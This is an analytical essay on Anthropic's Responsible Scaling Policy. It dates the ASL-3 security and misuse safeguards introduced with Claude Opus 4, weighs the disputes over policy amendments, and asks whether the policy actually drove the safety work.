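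Other employees believed the standard did not cover sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic probably meets this lower bar even without its limits on how fast data can leave its systems. He wrote this nine months after the launch and in the present tense, so his judgement is informed but does not establish what was in place on 22 May 2025. He also led the 2026 rewrite of the policy and had reason to emphasise the old version's flaws. But the admission is awkward for Anthropic, which makes it more credible.

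His account strengthens the factual part of Greenblatt's argument. Some staff did read the requirement more strictly, and Anthropic was not going to meet that stricter reading in time. The amendment then adopted the less strict reading. The old footnote also fits the stricter reading better, because the only insiders it explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state, as Anthropic acknowledged in the change log.

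The account also supports a better defence than the one Anthropic published. In the old footnote, Anthropic promised to mitigate "most" insider risk. Most employees may have had no access to the weights, so someone could have read the footnote in good faith as covering only those employees. Under the policy, when the text is unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic follows the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive and tries to clarify the text in the next update. If either of them had already settled on that reading, Anthropic may have been in compliance before 14 May, and the amendment was the clarification the policy called for.

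Anthropic did not describe the amendment this way, however. It wrote that version 2.1 "clarifies" the thresholds, but that version 2.2 "excludes" two groups of insiders. The defence also depends on an unpublished decision about what the footnote means. Non-compliance is therefore possible but unproven, though Anthropic's own text shows that it lowered the written requirement.

The choice between the two readings also affects what we can learn about the policy from the security work. If Anthropic could meet the lower bar without bandwidth limits, the final wording does not explain why it put so much effort into them. The stricter reading explains that effort better, because bandwidth limits also slow copying by an employee who has passed every other check. Staff may have worked towards a demanding goal that the company then removed from its written requirement.

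### The promise to define ASL-4

A separate dispute concerned Anthropic's commitment in version 1.0 of the policy to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Anthropic wanted to always have rules for its next model without having to write every level in 2023. On launch day, the journalist Garrison Lovely reported in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that Anthropic had released a model under ASL-3 without keeping this commitment.

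An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 rewrite. After publication, the company added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. In an online discussion of the article, an Anthropic employee said it was false to claim that ASL-4 was undefined, citing CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4. The employee added that the company had tested Opus 4 against both before release.

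The disagreement is mostly about what a definition has to include.

| Part of the definition | What version 1.0 promised | What existed when Opus 4 launched |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | A definition before training ASL-3 models | Thresholds in the policy since March 2025 |
| Tests for warning signs | A definition before training ASL-3 models | Tests that Anthropic had run on Opus 4, but no detailed tests in the policy |
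| Safeguards | No separate deadline | A promise of more information in a future update |

The thresholds were fairly specific. Anthropic set CBRN-4 at a model's ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. It provisionally took this to mean that, with the model's help, a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists could roughly match a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

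The employee's other example was a poor one. Despite its number, AI R&D-4 requires only the ASL-3 Security Standard and a written argument that Anthropic has controlled the risks from models with misaligned goals. AI R&D-5 is the research threshold that requires at least ASL-4 security. A model reaches it if it could produce two years of average AI progress in one year, which Anthropic estimated as a thousandfold increase in effective training compute.

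Lovely responded that the original promise had also covered tests for warning signs, which the current policy did not set out in detail. A footnote in version 1.0 supports a stronger objection. It explains that a safety level primarily refers to a set of safety measures, so defining ASL-4 would mean specifying its safeguards, and these were still missing when Opus 4 launched. But the more detailed promise elsewhere in that version mentions only capabilities and evaluations, so Anthropic could reasonably deny that it owed the safeguards by then.

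Both sides are partly right. Anthropic had not abandoned ASL-4 and had checked that Opus 4 did not need it. But it had dropped the original promise, as it said in the change log for version 2.1. That entry is dated March 2025, so the October 2024 rewrite does not fully explain the change. Lovely later corrected his article to note that a marked-up copy of the policy, linked from Anthropic's version history, discussed the change.

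Anthropic replaced its promise to define the next level with one to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, arguing that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. The mismatch between AI R&D-4 and ASL-4 suggests that the old numbering had stopped working. But the new promise is easier to keep, and Anthropic made the change 52 days before it launched its first model under ASL-3. The safeguards it left undefined were also the hardest part, since ASL-4 security would have to withstand attacks by states.

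Anthropic therefore eased two commitments in the two months before Opus 4 would have tested them, first the ASL-4 promise and then the rule on insiders. This makes the insider amendment look less like an isolated correction. In the comments on a reposted copy of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Lovely appears to have agreed that the insider amendment was the more significant retreat. The amendment also matters more for judging readiness, because it changed what Anthropic had to do to protect Opus 4, while the ASL-4 promise concerned preparation for later models.

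## Dating each measure

The changes in wording show what Anthropic had to deliver in May 2025, but not why it did the work. Start dates help explain why, because the policy cannot have caused work that began before the policy existed.

Two dates divide the history into three periods. The first is 19 September 2023, when version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect. The second is the day Anthropic decided to protect its next top model whatever the tests showed. That day is unknown, but it came after the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, so a measure that first appeared in March or April 2025 could fall on either side of it.

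The most useful date for each measure is when it first appeared in public. Work on it must have begun by then, and companies often work on something for months before mentioning it. This method dates the misuse safeguards more accurately than the security measures, because researchers publish papers while security teams have good reasons to keep their work private. The policy may also have influenced work slightly before its release in September 2023, since Anthropic must have spent some time drafting it.

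### Work under way before the policy

Anthropic published the post *Frontier Model Security* on 25 July 2023, eight weeks before the policy. Its main recommendation was two-party control for every system that developers use to build, train, host or run frontier models, with nobody having permanent access to critical systems. Anthropic said it was already implementing this control.

Anthropic was also implementing the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) from NIST, the US standards agency, and SLSA, a set of practices that helps a company prove where a piece of software came from and that nobody has tampered with it. Eight weeks after Anthropic told the public about this work, version 1.0 of the policy named both as examples of the specifications to follow under ASL-3. Of all the measures, secure software development most closely fits the description of existing work relabelled as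 an ASL-3 requirement.

The July post also points to a motive other than the RSP. A 2021 US executive order led to new federal purchasing rules, and software companies invested heavily in meeting SSDF to keep their government contracts. Anthropic wanted similar rules for AI. Any developer that hoped to sell to the government had a reason to adopt these practices with or without an RSP.

Work on the misuse safeguards also began early. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, which Anthropic posted on 26 July 2023, describes six months of work on biological risks, including more than 150 hours with leading biosecurity experts. The model sometimes produced detailed, expert-level knowledge, and Anthropic warned that the danger could become real within two to three years. Anthropic had also found that classifier-based filters made it harder to collect the many accurate answers a weapons project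 needs, and it had already added such filters to its public model by the date of the post.

These filters are the earliest evidence of classifier guards and predate the Constitutional Classifiers paper by 18 months. Anthropic did not explain how they worked or how well they resisted jailbreaks. But the post shows that the company was worried about biological weapons and building defences against them before it had a policy that required either.

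### What Anthropic had a year before the launch

In May 2024, eight months after the policy took effect, Anthropic published a progress report. Three teams were working on the ASL-3 measures: Security, Alignment Science, and Trust and Safety.

Most of the misuse safeguards were still research or plans. Anthropic was scaling up its research on classifiers and expected to use them to check the user's prompt, the model's answer and the conversation as a whole. It also planned to patch jailbreaks as they appeared and promised to red-team the complete system before using it. The May 2025 safeguards follow this outline closely, so Anthropic had settled the general design about nine months before it forecast that its next model would probably need ASL-3.

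Security was further along. Anthropic regarded the compromise of an insider's device as its most serious risk, so it had made two-party control one of its main focuses. It reported that staff had readily accepted the control because they were used to reviewing each other's work. It also expected ASL-3 security to change every aspect of employees' daily work, and its security team was spending a lot of time with researchers to avoid slowing them down. Anthropic did not mention bandwidth limits or allowlisting in this report.

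In the report, Anthropic also wrote that about 8% of its employees worked in security-adjacent areas after "a surge of effort", and that it expected this share to grow. A year later, it reported 5.2%. The two figures may not count the same roles. If they do, the share fell by about a third in the year Anthropic completed its ASL-3 security. The number of security staff would still have risen if the company's total headcount grew by more than 54%.

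The earlier figure weakens the case that the policy drove security hiring. The expectation of roughly 5–10% is in the Security Standard that Anthropic adopted in October 2024, five months after the company reported 8%. Anthropic already met the target, so the target could not have been a reason to raise the share. At most, it may have kept the share from falling further, since 5.2% is just above the bottom of the range.

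### Bounties and research from August 2024

Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced a bounty of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak against a safeguard system that the company had not yet released. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) dates the announcement to 8 August 2024. Anthropic was already running a small, invitation-only bounty with HackerOne, which paid people for finding safety flaws in its released models. The announcement mentions this earlier bounty but does not give its start date.

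Axios also reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot answers. This seems to contradict Anthropic's existing scheme, unless a small private bounty does not count as a formal process. Either way, bounties for jailbreaks were rare in 2024, although bounties for ordinary software flaws were common, so Anthropic was not just following the industry.

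The announcement also helps date the classifiers. Anthropic called the system under test only the next generation of its safeguards, but Axios said it reviewed the model's output. The later test of the strict classifier prototype, with 405 invited people, had the same partner and top reward, so it was very probably part of this bounty. Some version of the new classifiers therefore existed by August 2024, five months before the paper. Anthropic did not plan to contact the selected testers until the autumn, and it may have changed the system before then.

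Anthropic linked the August bounty to voluntary commitments it had made through the White House and the G7, without mentioning the RSP. When it announced a similar bounty in 2025, it presented the safeguards as part of its work to meet the ASL-3 Deployment Standard. Anthropic probably did not just relabel earlier work as part of the RSP, because it had already promised in its May 2024 progress report to red-team its ASL-3 safeguards, as the policy required. In the August announcement, it probably named the commitments its readers were most likely to know.

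The method for repairing jailbreaks has the clearest timeline of any measure. In September 2023, version 1.0 of the policy called for maximum response times. In May 2024, Anthropic reported plans for patching jailbreaks, and that November Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) published *Rapid Response*. They gave their defences one example of each of several kinds of jailbreak and retrained an input filter on about 1,000 variations on each kind. The success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for new attacks of the same kinds, and by a factor of more than 15 for altered versions that the filter had not been trained on.

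Peng and colleagues mention Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2023 public commitments, but they attribute both those commitments and the research on jailbreaks to concern about catastrophic misuse. So the paper does not show that the policy prompted the work. The project also began in MATS, a research training programme outside Anthropic, and the researchers tested their defences on models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral, not on Claude. The paper is therefore evidence of when this research was under way, not of when Anthropic had a working repair process. Three of its five authors also worked on the January 2025 classifier paper, which presents the classifiers as a way to protect models that need ASL-3.

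The last bounty before the launch used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to test an updated version of the classifiers. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced rewards of up to $25,000 and a closing date of 18 May, four days before the launch of Opus 4. The company wrote that it had been refining and testing its ASL-3 safeguards for "the last several months". On 22 May, it moved the participants to a new bounty on Opus 4, and this bounty has since become an ongoing program. According to the program's current description, *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, Anthropic also uses it to check whether its monitoring detects the attacks.

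### The dates side by side

| Measure | Earliest trace | Period | Source of the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-party control | 25 July 2023, in progress | Before the policy | Anthropic, security post |
| Secure software practices | 25 July 2023, in progress | Before the policy | Anthropic, security post |
| Classifier filters of any kind | 26 July 2023, in use | Before the policy | Anthropic, post on biological risks |
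| Repairing jailbreaks quickly | May 2024 as a plan, November 2024 as research | Under the policy, before the decision | Progress report; Peng and colleagues |
| Bounty for universal jailbreaks | 8 August 2024 | Under the policy, before the decision | Axios |
| Constitutional Classifiers | Probably August 2024 as a prototype, January 2025 as a paper | Under the policy, before the decision | Axios; the classifier paper |
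| Bounty on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Between 24 February and 18 May 2025 | Around or after the decision | Anthropic, bounty post |
| Security certifications | Held by May 2025, start not dated | Unknown | Anthropic, activation report |
| Egress bandwidth controls | Preliminary in May 2025, start not dated | Unknown | Anthropic, activation report |
| Software allowlisting | In place by May 2025, start not dated | Unknown | Anthropic, activation report |

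Of the measures with known dates, only a test of existing classifiers may have begun after the decision, so the decision to protect the next model cannot be why Anthropic started building its main misuse safeguards. It may be why the company finished them that spring, since a classifier needs a lot of tuning before it can run on ordinary traffic. If the policy caused the work to begin, it did so in 2023 or 2024, well before any model needed ASL-3.

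The table also depends on how broadly each measure is defined. Anthropic had a classifier guard before the policy if any filter against biological misuse counts as one, but the work began under the policy if only Constitutional Classifiers count. Almost any measure looks older when described more generally, so a defender and a critic of the policy could reach opposite conclusions from the same documents. It is fairer to date each measure from when Anthropic began the specific work that its case for readiness relied on. For the classifiers, that was the work on universal jailbreaks, which first appears in 2024.

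### Controls that other companies also use

The three undated measures all concern security, where the best evidence is Anthropic's own description. In the activation report, Anthropic says many of its new controls follow "best practices established by other security-conscious organizations". It says the same of many of its access controls and monitoring measures.

This is consistent with relabelling. Other companies that have no policy on catastrophic AI risk also divide up their networks, require security keys and control which programs run on staff laptops. Anthropic would probably have adopted most of these controls at some point even without its policy.

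Of the three undated measures, the certifications best fit the idea that Anthropic relabelled existing work, because business customers often ask for them. Besides SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, Anthropic lists CSA STAR Level 2 for cloud services and ISO 42001 for managing AI systems. Some of its controls must also have been in use for a while before it received the SOC 2 certificate, because that audit covers a period of time.

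However, the Security Standard itself required Anthropic to align its controls with industry frameworks, so a company acting only because of the policy would also have ended up with ordinary controls. This weakens the inference that Anthropic would have adopted a common control even without the policy.

Even when a control is established practice, a company still decides when to adopt it and how widely to apply it. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2023 that "it can be tempting to deprioritize security" when everything is going well. A policy can counter that temptation by setting a point by which the work has to be finished. It can also affect how many systems a control covers and how many exceptions remain. Allowlisting, for example, is fairly easy to introduce on a few sensitive machines but much more disruptive on every researcher's laptop, so a company with no deadline might stop at the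 sensitive machines. To judge whether the policy made this kind of difference, outsiders would need to know how coverage grew over time, which Anthropic has not published.

Bandwidth limits are the main exception. Anthropic considers them unusual and experimental, so established practice does not explain why it built them. They were still preliminary on launch day, which suggests the work began late or went slowly. Of the four security measures Anthropic singled out, this is the one most likely to exist because of the policy.

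Even the bandwidth limits may have had reasons besides the ASL-3 deadline. Anthropic wrote that it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection, and that these limits were a step in that direction. It may therefore have been preparing for stronger attackers than ASL-3 covers. The policy's higher levels could have prompted that, but so could ordinary concern about theft by a foreign government.

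### Two-party control, an early start with a late finish

Anthropic probably had two-party control in some form before it adopted the ASL-3 measures as a whole. It was working on two-party control before the policy and described it as already widespread at major technology companies, which used it against insiders and advanced attackers. The activation report lists it among the improvements that Anthropic made for ASL-3, but later refers to the company's "continued use" of it, and in the same sentence calls the bandwidth limits a "preliminary implementation".

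But Anthropic had not finished implementing the control when the policy began. The work was under way in July 2023 and still continuing in May 2024. In May 2025, 22 months after the first announcement, Anthropic reported an automated system for access to the weights. It had argued in 2023 that even young AI developers without large resources could introduce such controls. Either the work was harder than it expected, or other projects came first. A deadline could have helped in either case, and Anthropic's 2024 progress report did connect wider use of the control with its approach to ASL-3.

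The system also seems narrower than the one Anthropic first recommended in 2023, under which nobody would have permanent access to critical systems. The amendment of 14 May 2025 defines sophisticated insiders partly as people who have standing access to systems that process model weights. Anthropic would have had little need to mention such access if the 2023 recommendation had applied everywhere, though the definition does not prove that any employee had it.

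The control that Anthropic described in 2025 covers the weights, which the Security Standard protects. That is consistent with the policy deciding which part of a larger plan the company completed first, but an ordinary security programme might have made the same choice because the weights are the most obvious thing to protect. The early start rules out the policy as the origin of two-party control, but the policy is still a plausible reason why Anthropic finished this part by May 2025. The date when the last route to the weights came under the control would be better evidence than the date of the first announcement.

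### Classifier guards, a late start with several possible causes

Classifier guards are the opposite case, at least on the narrower definition. Anthropic developed the system it launched with Opus 4 after it had adopted a policy that called for much stronger protection against misuse and had included classifiers in its plans for ASL-3. The filters of July 2023 did not develop steadily into that system. In January 2025, Anthropic's researchers still described deploying Claude without classifier guards, protected only by its training, as the most common setup.

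This order of events is consistent with the policy having caused the work, but also with other causes. By July 2023, Anthropic had found that filters helped against biological misuse and had promised to keep experimenting with such defences. Its researchers might have reached the same design by following up that result. The company had also promised the White House that it would have its models tested for biological and cyber risks, and it cited those commitments, not the RSP, when it announced the first bounty for universal jailbreaks.

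Commercial motives explain the classifiers against biological weapons less well than they explain the security controls. The classifiers make the model more expensive to run and sometimes block legitimate requests, and most customers would never notice the benefit. The main alternative explanation is therefore that Anthropic was already concerned about these weapons before it adopted the policy.

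The date Anthropic deployed the classifiers is more informative than the date the research began. Anthropic published encouraging results in January 2025 but released Claude 3.7 Sonnet without the classifiers in February. When it announced the spring bounty, it said they had not yet been publicly deployed. It first used them in a product with Opus 4, the first model for which it could not rule out the need for ASL-3. If Anthropic had wanted the classifiers in place as soon as they worked, it could have used them earlier.

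The classifiers may not have been ready in February, however. The January version increased the computing required by almost a quarter, and Anthropic later made the classifiers smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also less capable in biology, so there was less reason to accept the extra computing. A company with no written policy that judged each model by its danger might also have waited for Opus 4. Because the RSP ties protections to what a model can do, a company following it would often deploy the same safeguard at the same time as a company responding directly to the risk.

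## Tracing how the policy moved work inside the company

Statements by people at Anthropic about their work are the best public evidence of why its researchers chose to work on classifiers and why the teams that run Claude agreed to build them into the product, since start dates can't show those reasons. Holden Karnofsky gave the fullest account in February 2026, on the day Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy.

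Karnofsky believes that, for the few uses Anthropic most wants to block, its models resist jailbreaks better than they would have "in the absence of something very much like the RSP". He says researchers made the classifiers a priority largely because the policy created pressure to stop jailbreaks.

He calls this a partial success. He is unsure whether it was worth all the effort it took, since Anthropic might have done more good with moderate protection across a wider range of subjects. His wording also leaves open whether Anthropic needed this particular policy or only some public statement of the same goal.

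### Six jobs that had to fit together

Karnofsky gives the research only part of the credit. Other teams have to put a classifier to use before it protects anyone, and he lists six further jobs that this involved. Anthropic's earlier documents contain some evidence of all six.

| Job | Earlier trace |
|---|---|
| Build the classifiers into the systems that serve Claude | Sharma and colleagues designed the output classifier to work while the answer is still appearing |
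| Keep those systems fast and cheap with strong enough classifiers | Anthropic cut the computing cost sharply after the January 2025 version |
| Change the systems as the classifiers change | Putting a retrained classifier into service could take days |
| Handle complaints about blocked requests | The first prototype blocked far too many ordinary requests for a product |
| Decide which customers get exemptions | Anthropic described manual vetting in the Safeguards Report |
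| Get partners to run the same classifiers | The Safeguards Report promised the same classifiers on every platform |

The people who did these jobs reported to different managers, had other priorities and held their own views about what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks that without a shared goal, only some of them would have put jailbreaks first. Protection would then have been weak, because one missing piece can make the rest ineffective. For example, an excellent classifier does little good if a partner's platform doesn't run it.

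According to Karnofsky, the policy helped in two ways. It made clear to everyone that the company was aiming for high robustness to jailbreaks, and it gave one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, a part in the many decisions that could affect that goal. The officer met regularly with people from different departments, and Karnofsky, who reported to the officer, advised teams on what they had to do to meet ASL-3.

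Suppose a biotechnology company complains that the classifiers keep blocking its vaccine research. The Anthropic staff who look after that customer have a reason to want the classifiers switched off for it, while the researchers who built them have a reason to refuse. Neither group is well placed to weigh the exemption against Anthropic's overall safeguards, so someone has to decide for the whole company. The policy provided a written standard for that decision.

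Other documents support parts of this account. In May 2024, Anthropic reported that the policy's many connected projects needed "a high level of central coordination" and that strong executive backing had been essential. It was building a Responsible Scaling Team to manage them. Cunningham and colleagues, in their paper on the later classifiers, credit different people with developing the probes, building the infrastructure, attacking the system and monitoring it on real traffic. They also thank Karnofsky for his feedback, so he was in contact with the people who built the classifiers.

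However, the coordination did not cover the platforms where contractors rated Claude's answers. The blocking classifiers did not run there for eleven months, and Karnofsky's list, which includes customers and partners, leaves those platforms out. He credits the policy with preventing this kind of failure, but Anthropic had not yet found the gap when he wrote.

### Embarrassment or blocked revenue

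When Karnofsky worked on the idea with METR in 2023, he expected fear of embarrassment to make it effective, because a company that has publicly tied safety to a particular measure will try hard not to be caught without it. He still thinks so after seeing the policy in use. He says most of its force came from everyone knowing that the goal was public and that the leadership supported it. Anyone who put the goal at risk met resistance, and the matter could go to more senior people.

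He puts much less weight on the threat of a pause. He says the old policy did not make people sacrifice all their other objectives, and he does not believe any leading AI company would slow down significantly because of such a policy. He accepts that "the company may have to stop training new models" is a stronger incentive than an annoyed leadership and a poor performance review, but he thinks very strong incentives do harm when the goal turns out to be the wrong one.

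Nick Joseph, a co-founder of Anthropic who led the first and largest stage of model training, described a stronger incentive a year before the launch. In an interview recorded on 30 May 2024 by 80,000 Hours, a career advice non-profit, he said the policy put safety teams "under the same pressure as our product teams". He said that once a model reached ASL-3, missing safeguards would stop the company from earning revenue and gaining users. Anthropic would have to succeed in building them, and spending money or trying hard would not be enough.

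The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether this had changed the culture. Joseph said it had, and that someone from a safety team asked him nearly every week when ASL-3 would arrive, because their deadline depended on when a capability arrived and he managed the people creating it. He agreed that the safety teams worried about not being ready and holding up the whole company.

Joseph said the policy also affected his own work. Anthropic had to test Claude 3 partway through training, and all the planning for that model depended on the results. His team scheduled the tests so that it would not have to stop because of poor preparation. He expected the ASL-3 safeguards to work the same way, since companies routinely plan ahead for commercial deadlines. He cautioned that designing the policy was not his job and that colleagues knew its details better.

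The two men may be describing different groups. The safety teams could hold up a launch, so they had reason to take the threat of a block seriously. An engineer or account manager with ten other tasks might respond more to knowing that the chief executive cared about this task. The two incentives also overlap, because holding back a flagship model over a missing classifier would be both embarrassing and expensive.

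The threat of a pause could have sped up the work even if the leadership would never have carried it out, as long as staff believed in it. Some apparently did. In an online argument in 2023, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". According to the critic Oliver Habryka, other employees said he should hold the company to its thresholds.

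Joseph's account is the better evidence about the period before May 2025 because he gave it while the work was under way, before there was an outcome to explain. Karnofsky was defending a new policy that had dropped the promise to delay, which gave him a reason to play down what that promise had achieved. But his doubts predated that defense. He had been pushing for the redesign since February 2025, and that July he told Wiblin that some competitors would welcome a slowdown at Anthropic as a better chance to win.

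Embarrassment also puts more pressure on a company when outsiders can see the failure. Anyone can publish a jailbreak, but almost nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether a control on the model weights is missing. If Karnofsky is right about what gave the policy its force, it should have advanced the misuse safeguards more than security.

### More security, aimed at fewer things

Karnofsky's verdict on security is more mixed. He thinks the policy prompted a concerted, company-wide effort to reach ASL-3 security. Anthropic built up its security capacity faster, paid more attention to the model weights, and put more work into a few measures, especially the bandwidth limits.

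He is glad of the extra capacity and thinks the limits are a reasonable bet, though debatable. He is less sure that protecting the weights deserved such priority, and he partly blames himself because he argued for it. He worries that Anthropic neglected what he calls the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that protect against all sorts of attacks but individually get little attention.

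This criticism is useful evidence that the policy changed what the company worked on. Karnofsky says it pulled effort towards particular measures, possibly at the expense of others he now values more, which a policy that merely renamed existing plans would not have done. Someone who wanted to flatter the policy would have said that it improved security in general.

Staff disagreed about whether the standard covered skilled employees with access to the weights, so the policy did not direct their work towards a clear target. That may help explain why the work concentrated on a few prominent controls, since people can agree on controls without agreeing on what they should achieve.

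Anthropic had made a similar causal claim before the launch, when its May 2024 progress report described the policy's threat models and security targets as "especially valuable" in helping the security team set priorities and motivate changes. That helps because the team depends on other people's cooperation. Researchers who need a colleague's approval before accessing the model weights will want a reason, and the team could point to a policy the board had approved.

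There is little evidence from the head of the security team. Foresight Institute's *Jason Clinton*, an undated biography of Anthropic's chief information security officer, describes his department's work as upholding the RSP. He joined in 2023 from Google, where he had defended the Chrome browser's infrastructure against advanced attackers. The biography shows how the department presents itself, but gives no example of a control the department built because of the policy.

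### The Safeguards Report as a check

The policy's clearest product is the Safeguards Report, which Anthropic prepared to meet the policy's requirement for an assessment of the safeguards. No customer is known to have asked for such a report, and a company could run the same classifiers without writing down why they were good enough.

Writing the report meant collecting information from many parts of the company, because Anthropic wanted to explain to its board and the public why it believed it met the standard. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, says this put the team in a much better position to see the biggest remaining weaknesses and which parts of the argument everything else depended on. He doesn't say which weaknesses they found or whether Anthropic fixed any of them before the launch.

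Karnofsky says the report also had an effect later. When someone proposed a new exemption or a change to the classifiers, colleagues would often object that "we'll have to explain why in our next update on that report". Anthropic could still make the change, but somebody would have to defend it in writing, which he thinks discouraged changes that would increase the risk.

This is a believable account of how Anthropic kept its safeguards in place, but it explains little about how the company got them ready, since most of the effect came after the launch. It also applies only to what the report covers, and Anthropic had left the contractors' platforms out of its risk assessment.

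Anthropic found the exercise useful too, and built on it when it introduced regular Risk Reports in version 3.0.

### What others at Anthropic have said

In its official February 2026 assessment, Anthropic said the policy "did incentivize us to develop stronger safeguards". Its example was the classifiers, which it said it had developed to comply with the Deployment Standard. It also said the policy had made the importance of safeguards clear to a large and growing organisation.

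Anthropic made no equivalent claim about security, saying only that implementing ASL-3 as a whole had proved feasible. Anthropic and Karnofsky therefore both make their strongest claim about the misuse safeguards. But their accounts are not independent, since they appeared on the same day and Karnofsky had led the work on the policy both were explaining.

Statements from before the launch are stronger evidence. In May 2024, Anthropic reported that the policy had given it a framework for discussing deadlines, staff numbers and trade-offs, and had revealed projects and dependencies it might otherwise have found later or missed. Anthropic called the policy "a powerful rallying point", said many teams' objectives were tied directly to it, and sent all employees quarterly updates on progress towards the safeguards.

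That fits Karnofsky's description of a goal known to everyone, and it dates from before he began spending much of his time on the policy. But Anthropic had reason to make the policy sound useful, because it was speaking publicly ahead of an international AI summit in Seoul and wanted other companies to adopt similar policies.

In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues, who built the classifiers, wrote in a footnote to their paper that they had done the work "as part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commitments". This is the best direct evidence on the classifiers because it comes from their builders and was written four months before the launch, and a month before Anthropic forecast that its next model might well need ASL-3. It shows that the researchers connected the work to the policy at the time, but not that they would have done something else without the policy.

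The policy also gave people formal authority to criticise. In *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, a talk given after the policy was updated, the leader of the company's stress-testing team describes the internal review required by the new text as one of the policy's responsibilities. But the team existed before this requirement, and by May 2024 it had already criticised the tests of Claude 3 Opus and its comments had gone to the board. In this case the policy seems to have made existing work official.

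### How far to trust the accounts

Karnofsky has an obvious interest in his conclusion, because he helped develop the idea of such policies, worked on this one and led its revision. His account also supports the design of version 3.0, which keeps the publicly declared goals he credits for the success and drops many of the rigid requirements he blames for the failures.

He also had closer knowledge of some events he describes than of others. He began to spend much of his time advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted the policy, or around September 2024. By then the company had planned its classifiers and was probably testing a prototype. So he can speak from experience about how the departments worked together, but his explanation of why researchers first chose classifiers must rest partly on what others told him. The footnote by Sharma and colleagues helps fill that gap.

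His account is more credible because he volunteers points that are awkward for him and the company, which people who only want to advertise a policy don't usually do. He doubts that the jailbreak work was worth the resources it took, admits he promoted a security priority he now questions, and reports confusion about what the security standard meant.

A larger weakness is that none of these accounts describes a particular decision, such as a launch that Anthropic postponed for ASL-3, a project it dropped, or a team it moved onto classifiers. The only staffing figure is the 8% who worked on security in 2024, and Joseph included protection against hacked computers and stolen trade secrets in that count. A dated internal plan showing engineers moving from a product to the classifiers would be more persuasive than another general statement that the policy mattered.

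### The case that such policies bend

Sceptics argue that a company will not let its own policy stop a release it wants. After Ryan Greenblatt criticised the May 2025 security amendment, one commenter replied that he had always seen these policies as public relations. He expected the company to rewrite the policy or the tests if the policy got in the way of a model.

Greenblatt disagreed about the motive. He wrote that Anthropic's employees believe in the policy and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, probably does too. But Greenblatt mostly agreed that the policy was toothless, because its less precise requirements depend on what a few leaders consider reasonable. He also doubted that ordinary employees could change an important decision by pressuring those leaders.

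Joseph had predicted the opposite a year earlier. He said that his team would refuse if he told them to train a model in breach of the policy, and that anyone who appealed to a higher level would meet more people who cared about the rules. Both predictions could be correct, because employees can refuse to take part in an open breach but have nothing to refuse when the company rewords a footnote. Another commenter on Greenblatt's criticism expected that the people making such changes would see them as necessary updates rather than cutting corners.

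Habryka objects that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky replies that changing the policy is far from easy, since version 3.0 took him about a year. That may be true of a complete rewrite, but smaller changes have gone through much faster. Version 2.2 followed its predecessor within weeks, and Anthropic lists four further versions in less than five months after version 3.0. A small change can still matter a great deal if it alters a requirement the company is about to miss.

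Habryka also questions whether the jailbreak work succeeded. His impression is that about ten hours of effort will jailbreak almost any model, a trivial delay for someone planning a biological attack, though he admits he has spent only about five hours thinking about the subject. His estimate mainly concerns getting a single answer, while the testers in Anthropic's bounties needed 27 hours on average to find a jailbreak that worked on every question. But even 27 hours is short compared with a project that takes months.

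If Habryka is right, the safeguards protect people less than Anthropic hopes, but the policy could still be the reason they exist. He also thinks they may well satisfy the ASL-3 commitments, which are the standard for judging readiness.

The events of May 2025 support the sceptics more on ASL-3's security requirements than on its misuse safeguards. Anthropic eased the security requirement just before the launch, but it left the wording on misuse unchanged and accepted higher computing costs and some annoyed customers. A company that always put the release ahead of the rule would have had little reason to accept either.

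### Other reasons to build the safeguards

Customers' security demands explain some of the ordinary controls. Businesses that send confidential data to Claude want certificates, monitoring and careful handling of access. They have less reason to care how quickly someone could copy the model weights. If customers had set the priorities, the work should have leaned towards general security, but Karnofsky complains that it leaned the other way. Customers also pushed against the work on misuse safeguards. Two of the six jobs on his list consist of dealing with people the classifiers had blocked.

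Fear of theft is a stronger rival explanation. Joseph said that someone could break in and take all of Anthropic's intellectual property, and that the weights were only one of several things to protect. In May 2024, Anthropic expected the share of its staff working on security to grow "as models become more economically valuable to attackers". It would have had that reason to improve security even without a policy, and any company in its position would probably have guarded its weights to some extent.

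However, rivals could also profit from stealing research documents, which bandwidth limits do little to protect. A company worried mainly about competitors would have wanted to protect those documents at least as much as the weights, yet in October 2024 Anthropic moved the secrecy of its training methods from the binding standard to a non-binding plan. The policy explains the focus on weights better than competition does, because someone building a weapon needs the model, not the methods used to train it.

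Fear of theft by a foreign government is harder to separate from the policy as a cause of the bandwidth limits. A government might well want the weights, and Anthropic saw the limits as a step towards defending against stronger attackers. That fear could have led to both the limits and the policy's emphasis on protecting weights. Karnofsky thought model weights should be protected before he worked at Anthropic, so the priority may have come from a view that several of the people involved already shared.

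Government commitments explain less. Joseph connected Anthropic's promises to the White House with ASL-2, describing them as roughly standard good practice. ASL-3 requires much more. Anthropic also wrote in 2026 that government had moved slowly on AI safety and that the political climate had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. There is little sign that officials were pressing the company to have these safeguards ready by spring 2025.

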